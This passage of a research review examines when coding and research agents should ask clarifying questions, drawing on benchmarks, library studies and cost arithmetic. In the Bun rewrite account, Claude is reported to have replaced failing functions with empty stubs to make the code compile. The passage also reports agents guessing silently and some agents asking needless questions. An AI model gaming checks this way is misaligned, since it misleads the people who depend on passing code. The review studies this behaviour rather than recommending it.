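Suppose a human team has a 30 percent chance of misunderstanding the client and would need 40 hours to rebuild the export. A question takes 15 minutes and prevents the error 80 percent of the time. Asking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 hours of rework, so the team should ask. Even if the team is 99 percent sure of its guess, it should ask, because the question saves an average of about 19 minutes of rework.

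Suppose a coding agent faces the same chances but can rebuild the export by itself, so an error adds only 15 minutes of checking and rerunning. A question takes 12 minutes, because the client has to stop other work, answer, and find their place again. Asking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 15 = 3.6 minutes, which is less than the 12 minutes it takes, so the agent should build. With these chances, a 12-minute question is worth asking only if an error adds more than 50 minutes.

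The rule also makes the dispute over Boehm's curve less important, because *R* is an amount of time, not a ratio. If an error would take ten seconds to fix early and a hundred times as long later, the later fix still takes only 17 minutes. If *R* were 33 minutes, the median for integration testing in the 171 projects, even the human team's question wouldn't be worth asking.

How disruptive a question is depends partly on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people need time to recover from badly timed interruptions, and someone who supervises many agents may have to recover many times a day. Waiting for an answer matters less, because an agent can keep working in the meantime, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out. The agent can also look for the answer itself, though each failed search may make the next one less likely to succeed.

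Decision theorists call the benefit of asking a question the "value of information", and several recent systems estimate it before each question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested such a method on four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, and found that it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer. This estimate is a better guide than how much uncertainty a question removes, because a question is useless if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

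*p* is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers can measure *d* by giving coding agents incomplete tasks with and without answers. But an agent that has never thought of an auditor will set *p* close to zero and build, so the rule can only help with gaps the agent suspects.

### Errors that nobody notices or nobody can undo

The coding agent's mistake takes 15 minutes to correct only if the client spots it. Suppose that one time in four the client approves the wrong file, and sorting it out with the auditor later takes 16 hours. An error then takes an average of 0.75 × 15 minutes + 0.25 × 16 hours to fix, or a little over four hours. Asking saves about an hour on average, five times as long as it takes to ask. Asking would still be the better choice if the chance of the error going unnoticed were only 4 percent.

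An action that can't be undone has the same effect. If the agent e-mails the auditor a file that contains every employee's salary, dealing with the consequences could easily take 40 hours, so the agent should ask before sending it, for the same reason as the human team.

The agent can still build the file first, since that is easy to undo, and ask before sending it. The question is then easier to answer because the client can look at the file. This is probably the best arrangement for most work of this kind, as long as the client understands what the auditor wants well enough to judge the file.

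### Producing work and checking it

AI agents have made some kinds of rework far cheaper. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating 535,496 lines of code took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

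Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, much faster than anyone could read them. Sumner had two other copies of Claude look for faults in each change, and he ran existing tests that made more than a million checks. The old program also showed exactly what the new one should do. An export button has no earlier version to compare it with, so a person has to judge whether it is right.

Sumner still spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before it wrote any code, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. When he later asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile (pass the language's basic checks), it misread the instruction and replaced functions that failed with empty ones. Sumner was watching the output, so correcting this took only one change to the instructions and a few hours.

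Other errors took longer to surface. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, Claude didn't have the right size for a list of long file names, so it used a placeholder and noted in a comment that the real value would come later. This cut the limit from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some users' projects exceeded. Despite the comment, the error got past two reviewers and more than a million checks.

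## Coding agents given incomplete tasks

When Claude did not have the right size for Bun's list of file names, it used a placeholder and carried on. Researchers deliberately give coding agents incomplete tasks to measure how often they fill gaps like this, and whether asking a question would have helped.

### How researchers build the tests

Researchers start with a programming task that comes with acceptance tests, which check whether finished code does what it should. They remove some details from the task description, give those details to a simulated user, and give the agent the rest of the description. They can then record whether the agent asks questions, what it asks, and whether its code passes the tests.

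Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, give examples of each step. This is how one of their tasks would go, with the sorting order borrowed from another example:

1. The original task is to sort a list of records by their "id" field, in descending order.
2. GPT-4o has instructions to replace precise terms with vague ones, and turns this into "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'."
3. A language model compares the two versions and writes a script for the simulated user. One entry pairs the trigger "sort order" with the reply "Sort in descending order".
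4. The agent reads the vague version and asks whether "organize" means sorting and, if so, in which order.
5. The question matches the trigger, so the simulated user gives the reply. If a question matches nothing, the simulated user has no specific requirements and tells the agent to follow standard best practices.
6. The agent writes the code, and the acceptance tests check that the list comes out in descending order.

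GPT-5 Coder asked the question in step 4. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked how the items were structured and took three turns to get to the sort order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking anything.

Li and colleagues count CodeLlama's response as a failure, but the original task they print doesn't mention the sort order. Python sorts in ascending order by default, so the code may well have been right. An agent that doesn't ask questions can still write correct code, so it's worth running the code as well as counting the questions.

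### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. GPT-4o wrote a short, vague version of each issue. The models worked with the full issue, with the short version and nobody to ask, or with the short version and a simulated user who had the full issue. This user also knew which files needed changing, and replied "I don't have that information" to questions it couldn't answer.

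Asking clarifying questions helped every model. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many issues as it did with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many. The instructions required questions in this comparison because the models hardly ever asked otherwise.

To see whether the models could tell when to ask, the researchers gave them either the full or the short version at random. A neutral instruction told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one called questions critical to success. The table shows how often each model stayed silent on a short version or asked about a full one:

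| Model | Silent on short version (neutral) | Asked about full version (neutral) | Silent on short version (strong) | Asked about full version (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

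With the neutral instruction, most of these models asked too little. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, needed or not, and for some reason made DeepSeek ask less. Only Sonnet 4 got better at both asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. It failed to ask for needed clarification 18 percent of the time, close to the 22 percent of QuestionPoint chats in which librarians failed to clarify a request that needed it, though the two studies judged this very differently.

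Agents may have asked questions more often than the table shows, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns. An agent that studied the code for longer before asking would be counted as not asking. The short versions also had less detail than naturally vague issues, which more often include error messages or bits of code. Missing information may therefore be harder to notice in real issues, but the agent has more to work with.

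When the models had to ask, the Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen six, but they got nearly the same amount of information. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched for them anyway. This would probably have annoyed a real user, but the simulated user didn't object.

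### Three ways to make a task unclear

A short version of an issue can leave out many things at once. *ClarEval* separates three kinds of gap, and applies each of them to 750 small programming problems:

- **Missing goal:** a request for the sum of all even numbers in a list becomes a request to "process" the list.
- **Missing premises:** a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string becomes a request for a palindrome "using" the string.
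- **Ambiguous terminology:** "sort" becomes "organize".

The researchers told eleven agents to ask about anything unclear and gave them up to five turns. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93 percent, while CodeLlama-70B recovered less than 40 percent. Two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Aider, both ran GPT-5, but Codex recovered 75 percent and Aider 40 percent, so the software around a model seems to affect its questions considerably.

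GPT5-Coder recovered a detail in 1.5 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder, partly because it asked several questions in one message. The scoring counts this as efficient, though a real client might not answer them all.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the missing information affected the code. GPT-4o passed the tests on 9 percent of the unclear tasks and 89 percent of the clarified ones. We can learn little about asking from this difference, because the researchers supplied the missing information themselves. Like the Maryland finding about librarians who didn't negotiate, the result also follows partly from the study's design, since nobody can guess that "process" means adding up the even numbers.

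GPT-4o did worst on ambiguous terminology, with 6.7 percent, compared with about 10 percent for each of the other kinds. That makes sense, since a request with no goal is obviously incomplete, while "organize the list" sounds like something you could just do. But the difference amounts to only a handful of problems. In whole conversations, most agents recovered missing details about equally well for all three kinds. (The results for first questions are less reliable, because two tables that should show different measures contain identical numbers.)

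### Which missing information matters most

Agents can't ask about everything, so it would help to know which gaps are most harmful. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) uses experts' notes on 112 badly incomplete issues to identify six kinds of missing information: the error itself, the expected behaviour, how to implement the change, how to reproduce the problem, software versions, and outside references.

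GPT-5 then rewrote the 500 issues from the earlier study, hiding up to three kinds of information each time. A coding agent attempted 700 of these versions without asking any questions. It solved 23.7 percent, compared with 43.8 percent when the issues were complete.

If a version hides both the error message and the expected behaviour, it isn't obvious which omission caused a failure. Shapley values, which come from game theory, can divide the credit between them. Suppose an agent solves 10 percent of issues when both are missing, 30 percent with only the error message, 15 percent with only the expected behaviour, and 45 percent with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if the agent receives it first and 30 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The expected behaviour adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full rise of 35 points. With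 six kinds of information, the average covers every order in which the agent could receive them.

In the study, error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and outside references (0.036). This order is only a rough guide because the margins of error overlap. The researchers calculated the values from statistical models that predicted whether the agent would succeed. These models were right a little over 80 percent of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right about 76 percent of the time on the incomplete issues.

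Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out isn't the information agents most need. This conclusion depends on two figures that the article reports inconsistently. In its table, error information is missing from 65 percent of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33 percent, but the text swaps the two figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out the information agents need most.

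### Questions that users can answer

A question about an error is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write clarifying questions for the incomplete issues. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the complete issue but not in the incomplete one.

The questions users could answer tended to be about something they could see or do. A user can share a stack trace, which records where the program failed, but probably can't say in what order the program's internal parts run. Asking for an exact value, such as the Python version, also helped, as did asking for a small piece of code rather than a description of the whole system.

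By this standard, only 37 percent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Real users could probably answer more, since they can run a command and paste in the result, while the simulated user could only consult a finished document.

The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better questions. It earned rewards for questions that the issue didn't already answer, that were specific to the issue, that the user could answer, and that concerned information with a high Shapley value. The table shows how the same coding agent did on 250 incomplete issues after different models had asked the questions:

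| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the issue was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so its real gain was needing two fewer questions. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the issue. CLARITI did best of the three by asking nothing.

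When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent. Something other than unanswerable questions must explain most of the drop, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34 percent, and its questions led to more solved issues. The researchers, however, interpret the drop as evidence that unanswerable questions do active harm.

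### New software for a client

An agent fixing a bug can often find what it needs in the existing code, but an agent building something new can't learn from the code what the client wants. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent gets an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client without any limit, but must then build the software with no further help.

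A task counts only if the software passes every test. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, also answers about five questions on what the client wants. This helps distinguish agents that misunderstood the client from agents that understood but wrote faulty code.

GPT-6 Astra completed 67 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 63 percent, and the weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39 percent. For two of the models, the researchers also measured what happened with no client, and with the complete requirements from the start:

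| Model | No client | Client to question | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This is the best evidence in these studies that asking raises success, because the models came up with the questions themselves and worked on the same 100 tasks each time. The effect is far larger than in the QuestionPoint chats, where clarification was associated with only slightly more correct answers. A librarian who gets a factual question usually has enough information to start searching, but an agent can't guess dozens of details about a stranger's business.

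The models still left many questions unasked. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models got 3 to 6 percent of the questions about it wrong.

In a further experiment, Luna and Flash could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. This lowered Luna's score from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The drop is a reason for models like these to ask early. The experiment didn't test the effect of showing the client a first version, because the simulated client apparently only answered questions and never tried the software.

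### Questions whose answers would change the program

An agent that asks early has to choose among many possible questions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, keep a question only if the answer would change what the program does. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists possible questions about the request, usually until two rounds in a row produce nothing new. It also writes two plausible answers to each question.
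2. It removes questions that have nothing to do with the program's behaviour, and those that the request already answers. In the second case it has to cite the passage that answers them.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different outputs for at least one input.
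4. It picks a surviving question, reads the user's reply, and checks whether any of the others still needs asking. It stops when none does, or after five questions.

Suppose the request is to organize a list by "id". The method keeps the question "Ascending or descending?" because the two groups of programs return the list in opposite orders. It discards "Should I use a loop or the built-in sorting function?" because both groups return the same list. It keeps "What if two items have the same id?" only if one of the inputs contains two such items, so it can discard a good question when the inputs don't include the relevant case.

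An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, wrote several programs from the unclear request and asked a question whenever they behaved differently. But programs can also behave differently because one contains a mistake. Tying each group of programs to a particular answer, and requiring two of the three to agree, makes it less likely that a mistake will prompt a question.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, using a list of the key questions for each incomplete task. On average across four models, CONTRA asked 38 percent of the key questions, twice the 19 percent that the models asked when they were simply allowed to choose between asking and coding. Of all the questions asked, 45 percent were on the list with CONTRA, compared with 42 percent without it.

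They also compared it with Claude Code and OpenHands, two programs that let a language model work as a coding agent. All three used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, and could ask up to five questions:

| | Key questions asked | Questions that were key | Complete tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6% | 21% | 5% |
| OpenHands | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| CONTRA | 21% | 19% | 5% |

OpenHands failed to ask most of the key questions, and it interrupted a third of the tasks that needed no questions. CONTRA asked over three times as many key questions as Claude Code and interrupted complete tasks no more often. But people normally run Claude Code with Anthropic's much stronger models, so the table doesn't show how it behaves for most of its users.

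Asking more of the key questions hardly improved the code. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, it asked 15 percent of the key questions and passed the tests on 62.5 percent of the incomplete tasks. With CONTRA, it asked 37 percent of the key questions and passed the tests on 64.6 percent of the tasks.

The likely reason is that GPT-5.5 often guessed right. CONTRA checks whether two answers would lead to different programs, but not how likely the agent's guess is to be wrong. The rule for when to ask depends on both. If nearly everyone who wants a sorted list wants it in ascending order, a question about the order passes CONTRA's test but still wastes the client's time.

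### Reviewing decisions after the work is done

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that works after the agent has written the code. It lists the decisions the agent made, what the request left open, and what the agent could have done instead. For some decisions it also writes a test that shows the difference.

In their demonstration, a developer asks for support for Brotli, a data compression method, in a program that fetches web pages. The agent reports that the work is done. The plugin then reports that Brotli needs a newer version of another component than the program requires, so some users won't get Brotli support. It also reports that the agent enabled every compression method the component supports, not just Brotli. The coding took 40 seconds and the plugin's report another 90.

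The plugin's reports state assumptions better than an agent's usual summary. On 40 small tasks, Claude Code without the plugin stated what was unclear, what it chose and an alternative for only 3 percent of the decisions it reported. With the plugin, it did so for 46 percent. Seeing the alternative should make a wrong assumption easier to spot, but the researchers didn't test whether developers read the reports or caught more mistakes.

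### What patient clients hide

The simulated users in these five studies have the answers in writing, never tire of questions and don't change their minds. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in *Ambig-SWE* that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people.

In *SWE-Clar*, a second model also checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and more than half of those were wrong. So the client made about 300 mistakes even with the complete requirements in front of it, and the checking removed most of them. A real client has no one to check their answers and may be answering from memory.

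Real clients also take time to say what they want. In the original Upwork conversations, nearly a third of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation, whereas the simulated client knew all of them from the start.

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users about 341 games, websites and small apps, then write down the requirements. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, based on real conversations between developers and coding agents. "Expert Nitpickers" give precise answers and stick to them, "Vague Requesters" leave details open, and "Mind Changers" revise what they want as they go. These three types made up about 80 percent of the real users.

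| Simulated user | Questions that revealed a requirement | Score for the written requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Nitpicker | 45% | 0.61 |
| Vague Requester | 18% | 0.43 |
| Mind Changer | 21% | 0.44 |

The score is the share of requirements the model got right minus the share it contradicted. The simulated users in the other studies are most like the expert, so those studies probably show how much asking helps when the client is unusually good.

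The models handled vague users differently. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped asking questions after two or three rounds with an expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with everyone. A simulated user will sit through 15 rounds, but many library chat users would have logged off long before that.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest share of useful questions but wrote the best requirements. The requests were about a dozen words long and represented an average of 193 requirements each, so the model must have guessed many of them. It may have had an unfair advantage because it also played the simulated users. A model can probably interpret a vague answer from a copy of itself better than one from a person.

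Even the Mind Changer is less of a problem than a real user who changes their mind. Chen and colleagues score every conversation against a fixed list of requirements, so if the user really changed their mind, an agent that followed the new request would lose points.

The users in all these studies, as in Jin and colleagues' test of interviewing, asked for the right thing and only left out some details, so no agent had to discover anything like the auditor.

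## Search systems and research agents in the librarian's place

People typed incomplete requests into library catalogues long before they gave incomplete tasks to coding agents, and the catalogues returned results without asking clarifying questions. *User revealment* (Nordlie, 1999) compared catalogue searches in Norway with conversations at a reference desk. In both, most people began with a request more general than what they wanted. About 45 percent of topic searches failed when people searched alone, compared with fewer than 10 percent when a librarian helped.

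The catalogue searches came from 173 sessions recorded over four weeks at one terminal in Oslo's public library. One user typed "Britain" and got 545 titles, then tried "Witan", "Crown council", "Monarchy - Britain" and "Parliament", which together returned one title. The Witan was a council of noblemen in England before the Norman conquest, so anyone watching would have guessed that this user was interested in medieval government, but the catalogue treated each search as a new request.

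Nordlie recorded six librarians' conversations at a smaller library and analysed 50 requests about a topic. One woman asked for material on events in 1895. She was helping to prepare a speech for her great-grandmother's hundredth birthday, and she left with photocopies of that year's local newspaper.

The real difference in success is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Nordlie counted a conversation as successful if the user left with at least one document and seemed satisfied, and library users are easily satisfied. He also left out conversations in which the user and the librarian hardly talked. But the requests in the two settings were very similar, and while the catalogue did nothing to change them, 60 to 70 percent of those brought to a librarian changed substantially during the conversation.

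Nordlie thought the conversation around the librarians' questions contributed more to their success than the questions themselves. The librarians asked an average of 2.4 questions in four and a half minutes, and 85 percent of these were closed. Users refined their requests unprompted as often as they did in reply to a question, sometimes because they had just seen a book that wasn't right. The librarian who asked the fewest questions had the longest conversations, and that librarian's users described their needs in at least as much detail as other users did. Nordlie attributed this to the trust the librarian earned by being eager to help and willing to discuss the problem.

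The exceptions were people asking on someone else's behalf. They gave a fuller description at the start but couldn't add to it later, as one would expect with an imposed query.

Nordlie also reports that open questions did no better than closed ones, but his sample is too small to show much about this. If fewer than 10 percent of 50 conversations failed, there were at most four failures to compare. And with six librarians, the one who asked least may have been unusually good with people.

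A language model would do much better than the Oslo catalogue with the search for the Witan, because it can read all five attempts together. The time librarians spent with the user at the shelves is harder to replace. They clarified the request for about 15 seconds at the start and spent three quarters of the conversation at the shelves, looking at books with the user. An agent that works alone for twenty minutes and returns with a report doesn't look through sources with the user.

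### Programs that interviewed library users

In the 1980s several groups tried to build the librarian's interview into software. Nicholas Belkin, Helen Brooks and Penny Daniels recorded conversations between users and the intermediaries who searched databases for them. For each remark in the transcripts, they noted its purpose and what the speaker had to know to make it. In *On the Nature and Function of Explanation in Intelligent Information Retrieval*, Belkin treats such a conversation as joint work in which the two people develop an understanding of the problem until it is good enough to search with. The group planned to divide the intermediary's job among several small expert programs that would share their conclusions.

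*A Reference and Referral System Using Expert System Techniques* (Vickery, Brooks and colleagues, 1987) describes PLEXUS, a working prototype for public library users that covered only gardening. A user could type "How do I grow peppers?" and the program would ask for synonyms and anything else it needed, then turn the request into a search and suggest books, organisations or experts. It also kept a description of the user so that it could adapt its answers.

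Most of these systems were just as narrow. One, called INDEXES, asked engineers about their subject, how much they knew about it, and what type of information they wanted, then ranked 15 reference sources. Its questions correspond to three of Taylor's filters but leave out the one he thought most critical, the person's motivation.

The programs stayed small mainly because somebody had to enter the vocabulary and rules for every subject by hand. PLEXUS needed several thousand words just for gardening. When the developers of Answerman, an agricultural system, tried to add the pages where specific answers appeared, it grew so much that they couldn't do this for the whole system. Several of these programs also asked their questions through menus, which wouldn't have included anything as specific as a great-grandmother's birthday.

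Language models have largely removed the need to enter this knowledge by hand. A model can draw on information about peppers and the Witan without anyone writing a rule, but it may use that information to guess instead of asking a question.

### Searching before you know what you want

A good question can also come too early for the person to answer it. Carol Kuhlthau, who followed students as they researched their assignments, divided a search into six stages:

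1. **Initiation:** the person realises that they need to find something out, and feels uncertain.
2. **Selection:** they choose a general topic, and often feel briefly optimistic.
3. **Exploration:** they read around the topic, find that the sources don't fit together, and become confused or doubtful.
4. **Formulation:** they settle on a particular angle, and things become clearer.
5. **Collection:** they gather material for that angle with more confidence.
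6. **Presentation:** they finish the search and use what they found, satisfied or disappointed.

Her model is still one of the dominant ones in research on how people look for information, according to *Reframing Information-Seeking in the Age of Generative AI* (Sebastian, 2025).

Suppose a student has to write about the British monarchy. If a research agent asks her during the collection stage which century she wants to cover, she can answer at once. If it asks during the exploration stage, she may name a century just to get on with it, and the agent will write a report based on a choice she hasn't really made. At that stage, the agent would do better to ask what has interested her so far, or to give her a short overview and let her react.

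In *Seeking Meaning in the Age of AI*, Kuhlthau questions whether everybody needs or wants the "answer engine" that AI developers promise. She thinks learning begins with uncertainty, and people should work through it themselves, with a librarian as an adviser. Her argument is convincing for a student whose teacher wants her to learn, but much less so for a nurse who has to check a dose before the end of a shift. An agent often can't tell from the topic of a request which kind of person is asking, but it could usually find out by asking what the answer is for.

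### What research agents do with vague requests

A deep research agent searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers test these agents as if people could state their questions perfectly, even though people use them for questions they can't easily answer themselves.

To see what real requests leave out, Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use an agent called DR Tulu for their own work for two weeks. When a report wasn't what they wanted, the researchers revised the request and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request included something missing from the first. Of those 176 first requests, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or a population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference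 about the answer, such as a comparison or a format.

Next, a language model removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests, and two of the researchers checked the results. "Non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers", for example. Some versions lost one kind of information and others lost everything at once. Three agents answered both the complete and the vague versions, and another model scored every report by what the complete question had asked for. The table shows the results for the vaguest versions in ResearchQA, the largest of the three tests:

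| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Score, complete question | Score, vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

In all three tests, the vaguest versions lowered the average score by 26 to 65 percent. Much of this drop was unavoidable, because an agent can't write about the right fungus if the request says only "a fungus". Removing just the scope or just the technical terms also usually lowered the scores, while removing preferences did less harm.

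The effect on a single report ranged from none to large. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When a question about methotrexate for eczema no longer specified moderate to severe cases, the agent covered them anyway and kept its perfect score. In a question about purifying biogas, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". The agent guessed both substances correctly, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

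The vague requests hardly changed the share of cited sources that supported the agent's claims, so a reader who checked the references in the report on tranexamic acid might find nothing wrong. The surgeon who asked would notice the problem quickly, but a patient's relative might not.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help either. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed no gap. This doesn't show that the statements did harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is too big to fill by guessing, as Wen and colleagues suggest, just as librarians may ask more questions about difficult requests. The study also couldn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, because no user was there to correct it.

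No one was there to answer GPT-5.4 when it asked, either, so the study shows how rarely these agents ask but not how much answers would have improved their reports. The study also leaves out commercial research systems whose steps outsiders can't inspect, and some of those may ask more often.

Wen and colleagues also examined the agents' searches. With a vague request, the agents jumped between sides of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. More of their search terms appeared in neither the request nor anything they had read, and so probably came from the model's training. The agents found more new documents this way but didn't make greater use of them in later searches. Wen and colleagues think a rise in such terms could be a sign to the agent that something is missing. The agent could then stop and ask after a few searches, when it has wasted little work and knows enough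 to ask a specific question.

The three junior researchers had no way to reply to DR Tulu, so each revised request had to start from the beginning. In effect, they used a whole report as a clarifying question. This worked because they knew enough about their subjects to see what was wrong and were willing to read another report.

### Are generated questions better than human ones?

If a search system does ask a clarifying question, a language model can write it. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, tested whether such questions lead to better search results than questions written by people. They used ClariQ, a collection of short, ambiguous web searches. Each search comes with several possible meanings, clarifying questions written by people, and a record of which documents are relevant.

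GPT-4 wrote several questions for each search at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random its word choice is. The model then scored the questions for relevance and for how much they were likely to clarify, and kept the best. A simulated user, given what the person meant, answered them. Siro and colleagues then added the question and answer to the original search and ran it with four search methods.

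The table shows nDCG@10, a common score for search results that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. The simulated user gave the answers in every column.

| Search method | Questions by people | Generated, fixed prompt | Generated, varied temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 0.280 | 0.276 | 0.298 |
| BERT | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.498 |
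| T5 | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama-Ranker | 0.622 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

The questions generated at varied temperatures did better than the human ones with every method. People who ranked the questions by helpfulness also preferred them to the human ones, which they placed fourth out of five on average.

The form of the questions may explain a lot of this. About 81 percent of the human questions called for a yes or a no, while 73 percent of the questions generated with varied temperature offered several options. If someone searches for "teddy bear" and the system asks "Do you want to buy one?", a no reveals little about what they want. Asking "Are you interested in the history of teddy bears, in making one, or in buying one?" gets a useful answer whichever option is right.

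Such a question also adds more words to the search. The generated questions averaged about 16 words and the human ones 10, so some of the improvement may come from the question's wording rather than the answer. Siro and colleagues could have tested this by running the searches with the questions alone.

Some of the other published figures can't be right. For BM25 with a fixed prompt, the first result was reported as relevant in 35 percent of searches, but the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document was reported as 0.141. Each search with a relevant first result scores 1, so that average must be at least 0.35. The direction of the results is plausible, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

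These results don't show that a language model asks better questions than a librarian. People wrote the human questions for a dataset without talking to the searcher, so they couldn't notice hesitation or build on a remark. The list of possible meanings was also fixed in advance, which favours questions that offer a choice. For the woman who asked about 1895, a list of topics such as politics, fashion and sport would have been less useful than a chance to mention the birthday.

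Siro and colleagues also had models write questions about rules, such as who is eligible for a benefit. Of the questions written by humans, 99 percent called for a yes or a no, which suits a rule that depends on whether someone is over 65. The models wrote more varied questions, and language models acting as judges rated the best of these above the human ones. But nobody checked whether the questions led to a correct decision about the benefit.

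### How often people and models ask for clarification

Models rarely ask clarifying questions in ordinary conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied "grounding", the ways in which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They had a language model label every turn in real conversations with chatbots from OpenAI and Microsoft, and in conversations where one person asked for help with tasks such as bookings and another person played the assistant.

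The chatbots and the human assistants each clarified something in 2 percent of their turns, while the chatbots' users did so in 6 percent. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but this compares the chatbots with the people they were helping.

The chatbots may have asked too few questions despite the equal rates, because "write me a resume" usually leaves more to clarify than a booking does. How often users corrected a misunderstanding is more informative. They did so in 18 percent of their turns with chatbots and 3 percent with human assistants. Instead of asking, chatbots tended to say too much, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. A long answer that covers several meanings can make a question unnecessary, but the user has to find the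 relevant part.

These figures are not comparable with the 74 percent of library chats in which librarians clarified the request, because that percentage counts whole conversations. A librarian who asks one clarifying question in a ten-turn chat has clarified in 10 percent of the turns, but the chat counts toward the 74 percent.

Shaikh and colleagues also collected 1,740 opening requests that seemed either to need a question or to be clear enough. One user wrote only "I need to remove a heart". When a request needed a clarifying question or a further question to develop the task, the models took the right step about 2 percent of the time. When a request was clear, they correctly asked nothing 96 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5.4's 18 percent in the study of research agents suggests that some newer models ask more, at least when a request leaves out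 a great deal.

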